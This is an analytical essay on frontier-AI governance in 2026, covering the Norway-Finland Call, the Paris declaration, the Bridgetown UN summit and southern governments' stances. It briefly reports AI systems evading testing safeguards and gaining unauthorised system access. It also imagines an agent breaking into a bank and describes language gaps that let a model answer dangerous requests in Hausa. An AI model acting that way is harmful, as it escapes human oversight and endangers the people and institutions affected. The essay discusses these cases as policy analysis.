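On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an appeal to companies and governments. Neither country has a frontier AI company, and the United States and China, which have most of them, did not sign. A group of smaller states was asking for stricter rules than the Bletchley signatories had accepted, even though the United States had abandoned the safety agenda in 2025. This suggests that the agenda did not depend on American leadership. Two meetings took up the subject in November, one in Paris and one in Bridgetown, Barbados.

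### Where the Call came from and what it asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had been in contact with other leaders about AI for some time before the launch. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) links this contact to warnings from inside the industry, including one from Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic. Støre said that if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

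The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They did not name a model or a company. Yoshua Bengio described similar incidents to the UN Security Council two days later. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

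1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

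The signatories asked companies for "mandatory" tests, but only a government can compel them, and the signatories did not promise to pass any law. They asked UN members only to "explore" an institution. Even so, both demands went further than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

The origins of the Call give the neo-Gramscian account some support. A warning from an Anthropic employee helped to alarm Støre, and Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, writes that the appeal echoes Anthropic's proposal for a global AI body. Governments had adopted the phrase "frontier AI" from companies in much the same way in 2023. But Støre also compared the AI companies to arms manufacturers, a comparison that someone following their lead would be unlikely to make. Under the Call, outsiders would test Anthropic's models before release and an international body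 would check the results. Anthropic would therefore give up control, though it might find that worthwhile if its competitors had to do the same.

### Who signed

The 22 people who signed at the launch came from 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission.

| Region | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
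| Europe | 11 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Middle East | 3 | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 2 | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia outside the Middle East | 2 | Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| North America | 1 | Canada |
| Oceania | 1 | Australia |
| Latin America | 0 | None |

Published counts differ. The President of the Republic of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, but a news report the next day gave 21 countries. By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

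On the strict count used for the summits, only two of the Call's 20 launch states, Kenya and South Africa, were southern, compared with nine of 28 at Bletchley. The Call began with a more northern membership than the summit whose guest list critics had attacked, and it had no members from Latin America.

The call also lacked most of the powerful states. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing on 22 September. Britain's absence was awkward because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

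A realist can easily explain this list by self-interest, but governments that sincerely feared the technology and had no industry to protect would behave the same way. Norway, for example, would bear almost none of the burden of a testing rule for companies in San Francisco, and would gain some influence over firms it cannot otherwise control. Canada and Germany are slightly harder for a realist to explain because both have their own AI developers, Cohere and Black Forest Labs, though neither company is at the very front of the field.

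The absence of the United States is a more serious problem for the neo-Gramscian account than the shortage of southern signatures. Canada, Germany and Australia belong to Cox's second rank of states, yet they were asking companies from the leading state, the United States, to accept rules that its government had not endorsed.

### What southern governments said

World leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly in the same week. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside China and the Western AI powers. It quotes only a sentence or two from most speeches, which is enough to show disagreement but not how much weight each government gave to AI.

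Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He accepted that there might be a danger and objected to one possible remedy. The objection was reasonable because Washington had cut every foreigner off from Anthropic's newest models three months earlier. Supporters of slower development could meet it by giving countries without frontier models some control over how the slowdown works.

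Nigeria rejected the emphasis on danger. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but also pointed to its uses in health, education and farming. In 2023 Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to catastrophic harm. A government signing such a text and then pursuing different priorities is one of the outcomes that should count against the claim of hegemony.

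India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models. He neither dismissed the danger nor endorsed international control. India had a practical reason to avoid both, since it wants to build frontier models one day and a verification body would then inspect Indian companies too.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was more concerned with procedure and wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Barbados will probably never train a frontier model, so it has less reason than India to fear strict rules and more reason to fear being excluded from writing them.

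Some of the Call's signatories wanted more than it offered. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and linked this to the continent's critical minerals and the need to process more of them at home. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, made a similar link to cobalt. Minerals are among the few things the AI industry needs that African governments control, so these remarks were closer to bargaining than most of the week's appeals to fairness.

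Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed rules of almost any kind. He promised not to regulate AI in advance and to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents. Southern governments had no common position on frontier risk, but Pakistan, India and Barbados all objected to a few states or companies deciding for everyone else.

### The Paris declaration of 9 November

On the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 people, in Paris and by video, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call.

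Macron's organisers had promised in February 2025 to move from science fiction to reality. Twenty-one months later he spoke of "real risks to our collective security" and published a call for action. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) starts from the premise that frontier models pose global risks, and its signatories named loss of control as one of them. The autumn's incidents and warnings explain this change better than American policy does, since Washington had not returned to the safety agenda. They support the view that governments respond to evidence, though slowly.

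Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only Sierra Leone is clearly southern. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. As with the Call, the totals changed as others joined, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

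Five of these nine states had signed the Call at its launch, so comparing the two texts can show what happened to the Call's demands when companies joined the signatories.

| Matter | The Call, September | The Paris declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory, with enough access for evaluators | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
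| International body | UN members explore creating an institution | Signatories see value in exploring "a cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents |
| Shutting models down | No demand | Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control |
| Liability | No demand | Governments recognise that the law should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders |

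The declaration is weaker than the Call on the first two matters and stronger on the last two. Its signatories also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to protect whistleblowers. They committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That commitment is only as demanding as the standards themselves, and the main US federal standards were still voluntary. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. It sets no shared limits on risk, so each developer can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous.

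It seems more likely that Norway and Finland accepted a weak agreement with companies while still seeking a strong one with states than that the demand was absorbed. Some of the evidence does fit absorption, since the original and the milder version are both on record, and companies that the original would have burdened signed the milder one. But the last part of the test is not met, because the people who made the demand did not go quiet. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne was still promoting the Call at Bridgetown two weeks later, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, and more governments had signed it in the meantime.

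### The Bridgetown summit of 23 November

The United Nations and Barbados co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, safety organisations, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The UN had expected ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. The programme did not cover military uses of AI.

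Governments did not negotiate a text, but António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on them to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that could not do these things alone. His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained that countries could build their own safety systems on the framework, which would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to secure it.

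The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the South's AI capacity. Participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control and proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips.

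At Bletchley, British officials had separated frontier risk from development and sent development to other forums. Mottley and Guterres linked the two again. Mottley argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people. Guterres, the head of the UN, said at a safety summit in Bridgetown that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and individuals, which he called "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He was raising the question of who controls frontier AI, which Leslie and colleagues had complained the Bletchley governments neglected.

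Mottley also made the most specific demand of the day. allAfrica reports that she agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to block the laboratory's models during an emergency. She wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale".

In Paris the developers had promised to shut down models within their control, which leaves the decision with them. Mottley wanted the customer's government to decide. Her switch would help if a model that ran the island's hospitals or payments began to malfunction. It would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from a server in another country. Barbados would then need the developer's co-operation or the right to compensation. Neither would help much if the attacker had downloaded the model.

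### Southern reasons to govern frontier risk

Some southern researchers reject the view, common among critics of Bletchley, that catastrophic risk is a northern preoccupation. In a paper for CIGI, a Canadian think tank, Cecil Abungu and colleagues argue that countries of the Global South need to care about highly capable AI even if they have no frontier companies. A cyberattack or an engineered disease can cross borders, and a poor country has fewer means of dealing with either.

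Citing the World Bank, Gill said at the UN that high-income countries had 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents and low-income countries had six. The Bank counts more than three times as many high-income economies as low-income ones, so these totals somewhat exaggerate the gap, but it is still more than twenty to one per country. If frontier models make cyberattacks easier, a country without such a team has a stronger interest than Norway in testing the models before release.

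Language is another reason for southern participation. The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on testing AI systems in a country's own languages. Models perform far worse and can be less safe in many of these languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hausa, and an evaluator in London who tested only in English would not find out. On this argument, southern participation would make the tests better as well as fairer.

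*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues, gives "safety" a wider meaning that includes deepfakes in elections, dependence on foreign companies for data, scarce computing power, lost jobs and environmental costs. When they wrote, Kenya belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes, but they found no dedicated institute anywhere in Africa. They propose creating one, along with a policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable first, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum.

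British officials had left most of these dangers to other bodies in 2023. An African researcher who supports "AI safety" in this sense has not necessarily accepted the Bletchley order of priorities. The paper is therefore poor evidence either that African researchers have been co-opted or that Africans share the fear of losing control of frontier models.

### Conviction or co-optation?

A critic can still reply that northern institutions have won these people over, as Cox would expect. Some facts fit that reply. A Canadian think tank published Abungu and colleagues' paper, and the countries that want to build safety expertise mostly need northern money and models to do it. Brad Smith of Microsoft said at Bridgetown that AI needed to spread faster in the South, and Microsoft would benefit if it did.

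But the reply applies equally to southern governments that reject frontier risk. Nigeria's refusal of "paranoia" resembles the argument Michael Kratsios made for the White House in New Delhi, that a focus on safety isolates developing countries. Nigeria's president also sits with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft on the new AI for Good Global Commission. A critic who calls Kenya co-opted for signing the Call, but Nigeria independent for taking a position that suits American companies, is only sorting governments by whether he agrees with them. Northern interests now exist on both sides, so a government's agreement with a northern party is very weak evidence that it has been co-opted.

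Better evidence would come from how people act when their patrons' wishes conflict with their stated beliefs. Grant records could show whether a researcher's concern came before or after the funding. A government that had only followed the leading state should have lost interest when that state did. Kenya signed at Bletchley with the United States and signed the Call without it, which counts against co-optation by Washington, though not against influence from European donors or the companies. South Africa is a clearer case of independent judgement. It did not join the New Delhi Declaration, which 90 states signed, but joined the Call, which only 20 had signed at its launch.

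Kazakhstan is harder to interpret. It has joined Pax Silica, WAICO and now the Call, so it may be signing whatever costs nothing.

Spending would be a good sign of conviction in a rich country but a less reliable one in a poor country, where a government may fear cyberattacks and still be unable to pay for a response team. It would be more informative to see what happens when a donor and a recipient want money spent on different things. If Segun and colleagues' proposed institute could get funds for testing biological misuse but not for tracking lost jobs, its later research programme would show whether the institute or the donor had persuaded the other. Ownership of the regional computing pools would also be revealing, because a pool that African governments controlled would be a real transfer of resources, whereas one that a company could withdraw would leave them as dependent as before.

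Mottley's demand is the best evidence of conviction so far, because she is asking the companies to give up control over their product and protection from liability, both of which they would rather keep. But she has little power to press the demand. Cox would ask what organised political challenge stood behind her, and Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could stop selling there.

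The European Union is a much larger market, and Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that access to markets should be conditional on agreement to the Paris principles. He and Mottley thus proposed using the same kind of leverage on the same day. A European rule could require developers to offer every customer's government the switch that Mottley wants. It could instead require only what the Paris signatories had already promised, which would suit OpenAI and Anthropic and put pressure on Google, Meta and Chinese companies. If European governments chose the second version after southern governments had asked for the first, the critics would have a much better case.
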